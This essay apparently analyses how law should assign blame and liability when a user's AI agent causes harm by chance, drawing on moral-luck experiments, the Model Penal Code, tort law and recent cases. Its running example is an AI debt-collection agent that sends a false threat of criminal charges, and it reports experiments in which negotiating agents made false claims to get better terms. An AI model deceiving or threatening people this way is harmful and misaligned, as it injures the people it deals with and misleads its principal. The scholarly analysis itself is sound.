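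Another experiment makes it harder to treat these judgements as a guide to what people deserve. In it, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then burns himself on a different piece. Participants blamed Jenny *less* for trying to burn him than when he was not burned at all. Cushman proposes that people use two processes. In one they start with a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other they start with an action and consider the person's state of mind. When Jenny's partner burns himself, the first process leads people to clear her. But it is hard to see why an accident she had nothing to do with should make her attempt less blameworthy.

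Each of Cushman's participants saw only one ending to a given story. Kneer and Machery tested whether the difference remains when people compare both endings directly. In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version, Anna returns to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth returns to find hers standing where she left him.

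When each participant read about only one mother, Anna received more blame and much more punishment. When 95 people read about both, 87% blamed the two mothers equally, but only 64% punished them equally. In a second story, a toymaker uses paint without testing it for lead, and three children either die or come to no harm. Of the 320 people who judged both endings, 83% blamed the toymakers equally and 55% punished them equally. Average blame was still higher for the unlucky one, because a minority distinguished between the two.

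Kneer and Machery also asked participants to estimate the chance of an accident. The average estimate was 59% among people who read about Anna and 47% among those who read about Beth, although the mothers had done the same thing. Those who read about Anna were also more likely to say that she should have realised the danger. In the toymaker story, the result no longer had a significant effect on blame once Kneer and Machery accounted for differences in these judgements, but it still affected punishment. They conclude that the effect on blame comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was after it has happened.

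*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes a similar "backwards inference" from outcomes to what was in a person's mind. But Kneer and Machery's participants thought that Anna *should* have known more about the danger, not that she knew or believed more about it than Beth.

Revising an estimate after seeing the result can be reasonable. If we had no idea how often Mara's agent sends threats, a threat on its first run should make us think that threats are more common. But it would be a mistake to assume that Mara should have had this estimate before the run. The stories did not give participants the actual odds. If Kneer and Machery are right, telling people that both agents had a 2% chance of sending a threat should remove much of the difference in how much they blame Mara and Lena, though perhaps less of the difference in how much they would punish them.

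Their findings conflict with Cushman's in one respect. Judgments of blame matched the pattern of judgments about punishment in his experiments, but matched the pattern of judgments about wrongness in theirs. Cushman pointed out to them that he had asked how much "blame" a person deserves, while they asked how "blameworthy" the person was. Unlike people who see both cases, the debtor and most of the people he complains to see only Mara's letter. They are likely to overestimate the risk she took unless somebody shows them Lena's run as well.

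### Lewis's penal lottery

Many of Kneer and Machery's participants blamed two people equally but would punish them differently. Lewis suggests how this could be consistent. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and care. Dee kills his enemy and Dum misses. Lewis thinks they are equally wicked, dangerous and deserving of punishment, so he looks for how punishing only Dee severely might still treat them alike.

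Lewis imagines a court that sentences attempted murderers to the same risk of death that they imposed. A man who exposed his victim to an 80% risk draws from ten straws, eight of which mean execution. Lewis then changes the procedure in small steps. The court could hold the draw before the trial. It could replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, and execute the criminal if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, it could treat the original crime as the re-enactment, so that the criminal dies if his victim did. Lewis sees no difference in justice between one step and the next, and the last is roughly what existing law does, with a short prison term for those whose victims survive.

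Mara's risk was 2%, so she would draw from 50 straws, one of them short. Suppose the full penalty for a false threat is a $10,000 fine. Under the lottery, a principal who accepts the risk pays this only if her agent sends the threat, so her expected fine is 2% of $10,000, or $200. Mara pays $10,000 and Lena pays nothing. The alternative is to fine every principal who takes the risk $200, whatever her agent sends, in which case Mara and Lena would each pay $200.

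| Runs | Total of certain fines | Average total under the lottery | Chance of paying nothing under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $200 | 98% |
| 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 13% |
| 300 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0.2% |

The two systems impose the same average penalty on principals, and over many runs a principal is very unlikely to avoid being penalized altogether under the lottery. The choice between them matters most to someone who uses an agent only a few times.

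Lewis is not sure that a penal lottery is just. He sets out the arguments as a dialogue between "Yes" and "No". Yes says that giving criminals equal odds treats them equally, and that we accept lotteries as a fair way to share out other burdens. No says that some criminals die and others go free although they are equally guilty. Lewis thinks that Yes is winning the argument but that No is somehow right. Of existing practice he writes, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

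One reason for doubt comes from a footnote of Lewis's. If the risk were exactly fifty-fifty, the court could reverse the lottery and execute the criminal only if the victim lived. The odds would be the same, so on Lewis's account this should be just as fair. Most people would find it absurd, which suggests that they think the victim's death gives the court a reason to punish and isn't merely a random draw. Lewis's account cannot explain why.

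Lewis's practical case for letting the outcome of the original crime decide the punishment is also weaker for AI agents. He thought courts had no other feasible way to match a punishment to a risk, because nobody can measure exactly how likely a particular shot was to kill. But an investigator can measure the risk of Mara's run by repeating it, so a court could set a fine at about the right level and impose it whatever the outcome. Finding the people to fine would be harder, because only Mara's debtor has a letter to complain about. To find Lena, the authorities would have to inspect runs that harmed nobody.

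## Liability that depends on what the principal intended or knew

Most serious offences require a particular mental state, called mens rea, and some civil claims also require one. Lewis assumed that his two gunmen acted with the same malice, but a real court would have to decide what each of them had in mind before convicting.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Each American state writes its own criminal law, but many borrowed from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that the Institute adopted in 1962 and that influenced new codes in 34 states. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, repeats its main definition almost word for word. For an offence that consists of causing a result, the Code distinguishes four mental states:

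- Purpose: causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
- Knowledge: the person is aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the result.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. If an offence doesn't mention a mental state, recklessness is enough to convict but negligence is not.

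Suppose it is an offence to cause someone to receive a false threat of criminal charges. The table shows the most serious mental state a prosecutor could probably prove in each version of Mara's case.

| Version | Mental state | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SELECTING | Purpose | She reads the threat and sends it in order to be paid |
| HOPING | Purpose, if she used the agent partly to get a threat; otherwise recklessness | A wish that had no effect on her decision is hard to call her object |
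| ACCEPTING | Recklessness, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | She knew of the 2% chance and went ahead |
| UNAWARE | Negligence, if she should have found out; otherwise none | She did not know of the risk |

ACCEPTING leaves the most for a jury to decide. The Code sets no figure for a "substantial" risk. A 2% chance of killing someone surely qualifies, but the same chance of frightening them might not. The jury must also consider the purpose of her conduct and what she knew. If she could have read the letter in a minute, the risk is hard to justify. But if most small firms send such letters unread, she can argue that she did not grossly deviate from how law-abiding people behave.

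### Long odds and purpose

Knowledge requires practical certainty, but the Code sets no minimum probability for purpose. *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton, 2020) gives the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he kills his target, a court would still find that he directly intended the death.

So in HOPING, a court could convict Mara of intentionally threatening the debtor, although Mele and Moser would deny that she did so intentionally. The two verdicts are compatible because "intentionally" means "purposely" under the Code. The court has to decide what Mara was trying to bring about and whether she caused it, but not whether she succeeded through skill or control.

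A low chance of a threat is also no defence for Mara on the runs that end politely. Under the Code's definition, quoted in Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law*, a person attempts an offence by doing something with the purpose of causing the prohibited result. If Mara starts 50 runs in order to get a threat, and one produces it, she has committed one completed offence and 49 attempts. In ACCEPTING, the 49 polite runs are not attempts, because she neither aimed at a threat nor believed one would follow.

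Under the Code, hoping that a circumstance exists is enough for purpose when an offence requires that circumstance, but when it requires a result, the person must have the result as their object. Suppose that the agent has already written a letter, and Mara sends it unread, hoping that it contains a threat. The letter's contents are then a circumstance, so her hope is enough. In HOPING, however, the letter doesn't exist when she starts the run, so the threat is a result and hope alone is not enough. It seems odd for her guilt to depend on whether the draw happens before or after she clicks, when in both cases she has a 2% chance of sending a threat and can't influence the draw.

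A purpose can also be conditional. If Mara tells the agent to frighten the debtor only if he ignores two reminders, she cannot defend herself by saying that she hoped he would pay sooner. Ashton cites *Holloway v. United States*, in which a man accused of carjacking argued that he would have killed drivers only if they had refused to give him their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence.

This rule does not make ACCEPTING a case of purpose. Ashton's definition of conditional intent requires the person to aim at the result if the condition holds, and whatever the draw produces, Mara doesn't aim at a threat. Without that requirement, one could say that Mara intends a threat on the condition that the draw produces one, but by the same reasoning everyone would intend every result they risk.

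### Using an AI system as an innocent agent

A person can commit a crime through somebody who is unaware of the crime, which lawyers call innocent agency. If a doctor gives a nurse a syringe of poison labelled as medicine, and the nurse injects the patient, the doctor is guilty of the killing. Under section 2.06 of the Code, people are accountable for what an "innocent or irresponsible person" does if they cause that conduct with the mental state the offence requires.

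An AI agent seems to suit this role, since it does the work and punishing it would make little sense. Gervais and Nay suggest in *The Phantom Agent* that an AI system used to commit an offence may count as an innocent agent, much like a child. But they limit this suggestion to less capable systems that are not agents, which would exclude Mara's agent.

The wording of the rule is another obstacle. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. Mara's agent is not a person under this definition, and it has no body to move. The definitions do not apply where a different meaning is "plainly" required, but it is hard to argue that a rule about innocent persons plainly requires a meaning that includes software.

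Prosecutors would not need the rule for many offences. If the offence consists of causing a result, Mara's own conduct can cause it, and the agent is like the doctor's syringe rather than the nurse. Ashton makes a similar comparison with a hammer but thinks the difficulty begins once a program acts in ways that nobody specified. That difficulty seems smaller for this sort of offence than Ashton suggests, because an arsonist causes a house to burn down even though he does not control how the fire spreads.

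Innocent agency is harder to apply to offences defined by conduct, and Ashton cites the legal scholar Peter Alldridge's view that it is unsuitable for them. Suppose a law punishes anyone who signs a false statement, and Mara's agent signs one on her behalf. Prosecutors would have to show that *she* signed it. That would be clear if she had used a rubber stamp, but less clear if the agent had decided what to state and when to sign. A legislature could solve the problem by also punishing anyone who causes a false statement to be signed.

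Even if a court extended innocent agency to software, the doctrine would attribute the agent's conduct to Mara without supplying her mental state, so in ACCEPTING she would still be reckless at most. She could not be an accomplice either, because an accomplice helps another person commit an offence, and here no other person commits one.

### Results that come about by an unplanned route

To convict someone of causing a result, a court must at least find that the result would not have happened without their conduct. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Bernstein argues that this test cannot distinguish an attempt from a completed crime when the result happens in a way the person did not plan.

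In one of Bernstein's examples, an assassin shoots at a victim and misses. The shot wakes a second assassin, from a different agency, who shoots the victim dead. The first assassin intended the death and fired to bring it about, and the victim would have lived if he had not fired. He therefore seems to meet every condition for murder, but Bernstein thinks he is guilty only of an attempt. The test can even turn preparation into a completed crime. In another example, Jane is driving to buy a hatchet to kill Jacintha with when she accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be Jacintha.

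Bernstein is right that the but-for test cannot distinguish these cases, but the Code doesn't rely on it alone. Under Section 2.03, a result outside what the person intended or contemplated counts against them only if it involves the same kind of harm and is not too "remote or accidental" to have a "just bearing" on their guilt. Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, gives the standard example. A man shoots at his victim and misses, the victim runs away, and twenty blocks later a falling piano kills him. Lawyers agree that the gunman is guilty only of attempted murder.

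Bernstein considers this wording as a possible repair and raises several objections. If a bullet ricochets off a slab of marble and kills the intended victim, the gunman should arguably be guilty of murder, so a rule excluding every unplanned route would excuse too much. This wording is not a blanket rule, however, and a jury can decide that a ricochet is not *too* accidental. Bernstein also doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between normal and deviant routes. This objection is stronger, because the phrase "just bearing" gives a jury little help in deciding whether a death should count toward guilt. But juries often apply vague standards, including the "reasonable person" standard for negligence, and they would probably agree about the piano.

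The position of the words in the Code creates a more serious problem. As Robinson points out, the drafters made remoteness part of the rules about mental states, so it matters only if the result was not what the person had in mind. But the first assassin wanted his victim to die of a gunshot, and the victim did. If the result is simply death by gunshot, it was within his purpose and the exception for remote results never applies. To apply the exception, a court must treat exactly how the victim died as part of the result. It would then have to compare the intended details with the actual ones in ordinary cases too, such as when a gunman aims at the heart but hits a lung. Nothing else in the Code requires the prosecution to prove that a killer intended such details.

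Robinson would instead make remoteness part of the definition of causing a result. A person would cause a result only if it would not have happened without their conduct and was not too remote or accidental. This gives the right answer for the piano and probably for the two assassins, regardless of which details the gunman had in mind. Robinson lists only eight states that adopted the Code's own version.

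On either version, the random draw in HOPING should not protect Mara from liability. She started the run so that it might produce a threat, and it did, so the threat came about in the way she had in mind. If the agent had instead sent a polite reminder, and the debtor's business partner had happened to read it, panicked and threatened the debtor with criminal charges, Mara would have got the result she wanted but would be guilty only of an attempt.

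Section 2.03 has a similar rule for recklessness, under which the harm must fall within the risk the person was aware of. A harm that differs from that risk only in who suffers it still counts. If the agent misreads an address and sends the threat to the debtor's neighbour, Mara in ACCEPTING cannot excuse herself by saying she only risked threatening the debtor.

Some states, including New Jersey, have added a requirement that the result not depend too much on another's "volitional act". This rule might protect Mara if she hired a human debt collector who chose to make a threat, but it would probably not protect her if an AI agent made the same threat, since software is not a person who acts under the Code's definitions. She could therefore face more criminal liability for using an agent than for hiring a human who was just as likely to make a threat.

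### Knowing that someone will be harmed

American civil law defines intention more broadly than the Code defines purpose. Under the Restatements of Torts, which summarise the law on compensation for wrongs, a person intends a result if they aim at it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 Washington State case, a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. The court held that he would have the required intent if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not mean to hurt her.

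The boy's case involved one woman and one chair. The answer is less clear when a firm is certain that its activity will harm someone but doesn't know whom. Over 300 runs, Mara's chance of threatening at least one debtor is 99.8%, but the risk to each debtor depends on how she distributes the letters.

| Letters sent | Chance that somebody is threatened | Chance that a particular debtor is threatened |
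|---|---|---|
| 1 letter to 1 debtor | 2% | 2% |
| 1 letter to each of 300 debtors | 99.8% | 2% |
| 30 letters to each of 10 debtors | 99.8% | 45% |
| 300 letters to 1 debtor | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The official comments to the Restatement (Third) of Torts recommend limiting the substantial-certainty test to cases where a person knows that they will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. Mara clearly meets this condition if she sends all 300 letters to one debtor, and clearly fails it if she sends one letter. Ten debtors are a small class, but they may live far apart. It would be strange if their addresses mattered, since she writes to all of them from the same computer. The limit to a localised area makes more sense for physical dangers such as explosions.

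In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons compares an engineer who knows that a particular worker will die if construction continues with one who knows only that several people will probably die on a large project, as happens on such projects. Most people would judge the first much more harshly. One explanation is that large projects are often worth their risks, while continuing construction when a particular worker will die almost never is. But Simons thinks the two engineers also differ in culpability. He argues that a person who reaches certainty only by adding up many small risks lacks the especially culpable kind of knowledge that the first engineer has.

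Simons's argument fits the case where each of 300 debtors gets one letter. Mara treats each of them as she would treat a single debtor, with the same care from first to last. The argument is weaker if she concentrates the risk on a few people. If ten debtors get 30 letters each, each debtor has an almost even chance of receiving a threat.

The Code's wording is less favourable to Mara than Simons's argument. The Code requires only that a person be aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause "such a result", and it defines "conduct" to include, where relevant, a series of acts. If the offence is causing *somebody* to receive a false threat, a prosecutor could treat the 300 runs as one series and argue that she knowingly caused that result.

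A good reason to resist this reading is that the definition of recklessness requires an *unjustifiable* risk, while the definition of knowledge doesn't mention justification. If adding up risks were enough for knowledge, a careful builder of a useful bridge would knowingly cause a death and need a separate defence, whereas the builder of a small shed would need none. It seems better to treat such builders, and Mara, as taking risks that may or may not be justified. Even so, a principal with 300 expected letters has more reason to read them than a principal with one, so a jury could more easily find the first principal's risk unjustifiable.

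### Choosing not to find out

Mara might try to stay in UNAWARE by avoiding any information about the threats. The doctrine of wilful blindness addresses this. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The US Supreme Court treated the company as knowing about the infringement. The two basic requirements for this are that the person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

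Suppose other firms tell Mara that the agent sometimes threatens debtors. She believes them, switches off the log of sent letters, and tells her staff not to pass on complaints. A court could treat her as knowing that the agent makes threats. But this does not mean she knew it would make one on the next run, because the agent's tendency is an existing fact and the next letter is a future result. The Code requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result. For a single run, wilful blindness can therefore move Mara from UNAWARE to ACCEPTING, but no further.

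Gervais and Nay would go further. They argue that people who deploy AI agents in areas such as finance can stress-test them, and that failing to do so may support an inference that they were aware of the danger. They also argue that experiments make a deployer's claim of ignorance less believable. In their own experiments, AI agents kept pursuing their goals through a series of obstacles, and agents in a negotiation used deception to get better terms. As such evidence accumulates, Gervais and Nay expect courts to treat more deployments as reckless and to reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented.

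They are right that a principal who has read such findings cannot plausibly call every deception a surprise. But failing to test an agent is usually evidence of carelessness rather than knowledge. Mara may not have tested hers because she was busy or it had a good reputation. Recklessness also requires her to be aware of a risk of that particular harm. Knowing that AI agents are unpredictable is not enough, because then nearly everyone who used one would count as aware of the risk of nearly every harm it could do. Knowing that agents bluff in negotiations is more relevant, since a false threat of criminal charges is a kind of bluff.

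Gervais and Nay also consider endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a risk whether or not it leads to harm. A law against recklessly deploying an agent would apply equally to Mara and Lena, who took the same risk, and prosecutors would not have to decide whether either intended a particular letter. Gervais and Nay warn that such a law could discourage innovation if it were too broad.

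### Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts

Civil courts have had to decide what a firm knew when its software acted without supervision. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. After a fault in Quoine's systems, B2C2's program sold ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

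Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. The court found that he had not expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price, and had not tried to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won on this point. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the price, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

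The majority's approach suits a program whose rules its author wrote and could understand. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, stressed that the programs in the case were deterministic and did only what someone had programmed them to do. He left open how courts should attribute knowledge when a computer could be said to have a mind of its own.

Mara's agent would belong in the category he left open, even though it may also be deterministic once the seed and inputs are fixed. B2C2's programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoin and could have said in advance when the program would use it, but nobody chose the words of Mara's letter. The developers' knowledge is a poor substitute for the programmer's because they know nothing about her debtor. What Mara knew when she wrote the instruction is more relevant, and she may have learned more before the letter went out. Mance's approach would be easier to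 apply to her agent, since a court can judge how a reasonable person would have understood the letter without finding anybody who foresaw it.

### Looking for intent in the algorithm

A court could also look for intent in the program itself. Ashton proposes definitions for this, based on English law, in which judges usually leave juries to decide what "intent" means. Under these definitions, a program *directly* intends a result if it chooses an action that can foreseeably cause the result and it desires or aims at that result. It *obliquely* intends a result if it directly intends something else and knows that the result is almost certain to accompany it. The second definition follows *R v Woollin*, in which the House of Lords held that a jury may infer an intention to kill or seriously injure only if that harm was "a virtual certainty" and the defendant realised this.

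Ashton measures desire with a program's value function, which estimates how well the program will do from each position. In one example, a delivery drone crosses a city of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one, and it is an offence to fly intentionally over the central square. The drone's value function gives its starting position a score of −2.8, the score for two diagonal moves through the centre. Ashton concludes that the drone directly intended to enter the forbidden square. In another version, the wind blows the drone into the centre. Its starting score was −3.4, the score for going around, so it did not intend to enter.

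The second result shows how records could help a court separate chance from intention, because they would show that the drone had not planned on the wind. The first result is less convincing. The drone aimed for the central square because it was on the shortest route, but it did not aim to be in a *forbidden* square. Both descriptions refer to the same position, so the value function cannot distinguish them.

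Ashton also warns that some programs react to their surroundings without predicting the consequences of what they do. If a court judged such a program only by what it could foresee, the program might never count as intending to break the law, and its owner might escape liability too. Ashton therefore thinks courts may have to judge programs by an objective standard. Courts may already have a way to hold the owner liable. If Mara chose an agent because it kept no record of the likely effects of its letters, that choice would be evidence that she was avoiding the truth.

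## Liability that does not depend on intent

A debtor who sues Mara for negligence has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused him a kind of harm that the law compensates. He doesn't have to prove what she wanted or find an intention in her software. Civil law sometimes makes people pay even when they were careful, and lawyers disagree about whether it should hold people who use AI agents liable in this way.

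### How much care a rare harm requires

Courts often refuse compensation for fright alone, so suppose that a false threat makes a debtor ill and costs him $500 in medical bills. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are careless if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

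B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts do not apply this formula strictly, but it shows how the probability of harm matters. Suppose Mara can either read each letter before it goes out, which costs her $1 in time, or buy a $300 filter that blocks every threat.

| Chance of a threat per letter | Expected harm per letter | Is it careless not to read the letters? | Letters needed to justify the filter |
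|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | Yes | More than 30 |
| 0.2% | $1 | Borderline | More than 300 |
| 0.01% | $0.05 | No | More than 6,000 |

The number of letters doesn't affect whether Mara should read each one, because reading a letter protects only the debtor it is addressed to. It does affect whether a firm should buy the filter, because one filter protects every debtor. A large firm may therefore have to buy a filter that a small firm can reasonably do without.

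Saying that this threat was an unlucky draw would not help Mara. A court would judge the care she took before the run, when nobody knew what the draw would be. Low odds would help her only if they made the available precautions not worth taking.

The debtor must also show that Mara's *carelessness* made a difference. This is easy if Mara should have read the letter, because she would have seen the threat. It is harder if reasonable care meant only testing the agent before using it. If each letter had a 2% chance of containing a threat, 35 trial letters would have had a 51% chance of revealing the problem, and 30 would have had a 45% chance. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, so if Mara did no tests, she might lose if she should have done 35 and win if she should have done only 30.

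### Employers and contracts

Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employers chose and supervised them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Gervais and Nay quote, the course of work includes anything an employee does while "performing work assigned by the employer". If Mara's employee sent a false threat while collecting a debt for her, she would probably be liable even if she had told him to be polite.

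This rule may not cover AI agents, because an employee is a person who can commit a wrong, and an AI agent is not a person in law. Gervais and Nay would extend the rule to them. They argue that people who delegate discretion should bear the risk of how the agent uses it, so a broad instruction such as "get this invoice paid" would increase Mara's exposure to liability. They also argue that principals often understand their systems better than the people those systems deal with do. That is a good reason to make Mara pay instead of leaving the loss with the debtor, who knows nothing about her agent, but a weaker reason to make her pay instead of the developer, who knows far more about the agent than she does.

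In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. The judge decided only that his allegations, if true, could support the claim. Hilbert therefore overstates the ruling in describing it as one that held a company liable under agency law for using AI to screen job applicants. The ruling also does not show that a program can be an agent in law, because the alleged agent is Workday, not its software.

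Contract law has clearer rules for software. Gervais and Nay explain that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law nearly every state has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act both allow "electronic agents" to form contracts that no human reviews. The decision to use the software for transactions supplies the necessary intention. Contract law has never given much weight to private intentions. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the agreement because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously.

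Suppose a debtor owes Mara $10,000 and her agent, on an unlucky draw, offers to settle for $8,000. If the debtor accepts, Mara probably has to honour the offer, because creditors often make such offers and she let the agent write on her behalf. If the agent instead offers to settle for $8, the debtor cannot reasonably believe that she means it. Whether an offer legally binds Mara depends on how it looks to the person who receives it, even though the two offers might be equally improbable.

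### Defective products

The debtor could also sue the developer. American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was.

Every copy of a model has the same chance of producing a rare threat, so that chance is part of the design, as Hilbert's comparison with a die implies. A manufacturing defect can be just as rare, but it makes one product differ from the others, as when one bottle in thousands is flawed. Because the chance of a threat is part of the design, the debtor would probably have to show that the developer could reasonably have made threats rarer, perhaps by adding a filter.

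American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, which made product liability claims difficult. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* partly departed from that approach. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot, and his mother sued for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the Constitution might have protected. Gervais and Nay emphasise that the claims concerned foreseeable risks of the design and did not require proof that the chatbot or its developers intended harm.

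However, Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the mother's allegations were true. Character Technologies and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. No court decided whether the chatbot was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a debtor might have a claim if the threat made them ill, but not if it only frightened them. It applies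 mainly to manufacturers, so it would rarely make a user like Mara liable.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases involving AI. The Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025, not in early 2024 as Gervais and Nay write. A negligence claim against Mara in the EU would therefore still depend mainly on national law.

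### Ayres and Balkin's case for objective standards

The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could escape liability by using programs that have no intentions. They propose that courts should presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts should instead judge whether the people who designed and used the program acted reasonably.

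The presumption would make the random draw much less important. Mara's instruction had only a 2% chance of producing a threat, but a threat is very likely to cause fear. If a court presumes that the agent had an intention when the agent sent the letter, the 2% no longer matters, because the draw had already happened. The court would still have to attribute that presumed intention to Mara before it could make her pay.

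Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers what people actually had in mind mainly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that he had some awareness that his words were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of punishment. AI programs have no political liberty and cannot be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give them the same protection.

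But the people who make and use AI programs can fear liability. A developer might respond to lawsuits by making its agent refuse to write any firm letter, including lawful ones. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of people who want to receive what an AI program produces, and reply that the law does not protect malicious speakers just because they have willing listeners. Their reply does not address lawful letters that never get written. Still, a creditor having to write a firm letter herself matters less than a newspaper dropping a true story about a politician, so the objection has little force in Mara's case.

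Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower the duty of care a person owes. Otherwise, firms could reduce their liability by replacing their staff with AI. What the rule requires depends on whether we compare the AI agent to an employee or to an independent contractor. If Mara took every precaution but her employee sent a false threat, she would have to pay even though she was not at fault. If an outside collection firm she hired sent it, she usually would not have to pay, because people are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors.

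One could also object that an employer's liability is not a duty of care, since it applies however careful the employer was. On that reading, the rule would not make a careful Mara pay. But she could then reduce her liability by replacing her employee with an agent, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

Ayres and Balkin's position is less clear when they discuss defamation. They say that users must take reasonable steps to check what a language model writes about people, but may reasonably rely on the model if false statements become rare enough. The victim of a rare error would then have no claim against a user who relied on the model, but could have sued an employer whose employee made the same error at work. Ayres and Balkin also want AI companies to bear the costs of the risks they impose on others. A duty to act reasonably does not fully achieve this, because victims bear whatever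 harm remains after reasonable precautions.

### Gervais and Nay's case for functional intention

Gervais and Nay think the law uses intention to allocate responsibility, not to describe someone's state of mind. Courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, such as a claim for compensation, without treating it as intentional in criminal law. The system would not become a legal person, and humans would remain liable. Gervais and Nay propose five factors, which the table applies to Mara's agent.

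| Factor | What supports treating the conduct as intentional | Mara's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own strategy | Strong, since it chose to threaten |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its goal | Strong if the debtor had ignored reminders, weak if this was the first letter |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design encourages trust or emotional attachment | Weak, since the debtor feared the letter but did not rely on the agent |
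| Opacity | Nobody can explain its behaviour | Strong, unless records reveal the reason |
| Deployment context | The field is high-risk or the people affected are vulnerable | Fairly strong if the debtor is in serious financial trouble |

Gervais and Nay assign no weights to the factors, so two courts could easily disagree about Mara's agent. Opacity and deployment context also have nothing to do with whether the agent acted for a purpose. A machine that behaved at random in a hospital would score highly on both. These two factors are better understood as reasons to make it easier for victims to win. Gervais and Nay could accept this, since they see intention as a tool, but a court would be clearer if it openly relaxed the burden of proof instead of calling the conduct intentional.

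Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working server program with a login system. Over 50 trials, it faced missing software, file permission errors, network conflicts and corrupted settings, in random order and with varying severity. The agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that the harder conditions forced it to abandon a failing approach altogether, for instance by changing programming language.

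In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to minimise cost, keep flexibility and get access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a template or a negotiating strategy. Every session ended in agreement, usually in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents invented new contract terms and made false claims, such as citing budget limits that nobody had given them.

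Courts infer purpose when a person persists and adapts, and Gervais and Nay argue that courts cannot dismiss the same signs in a machine. They acknowledge that they tested only some kinds of behaviour, in controlled environments, and that the results do not show whether the machines are conscious. They also report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. They present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for caution, because an AI system helped to judge how purposeful AI systems are.

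Fifty trials can easily miss rare behaviour. If the agent changed its goal in 2% of trials, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no changes in 50. We also cannot infer much about an agent's methods from its constant goal. Mara's agent tries to get her paid whether it writes a polite reminder or a threat, so its constant goal does not show that it was disposed to use threats.

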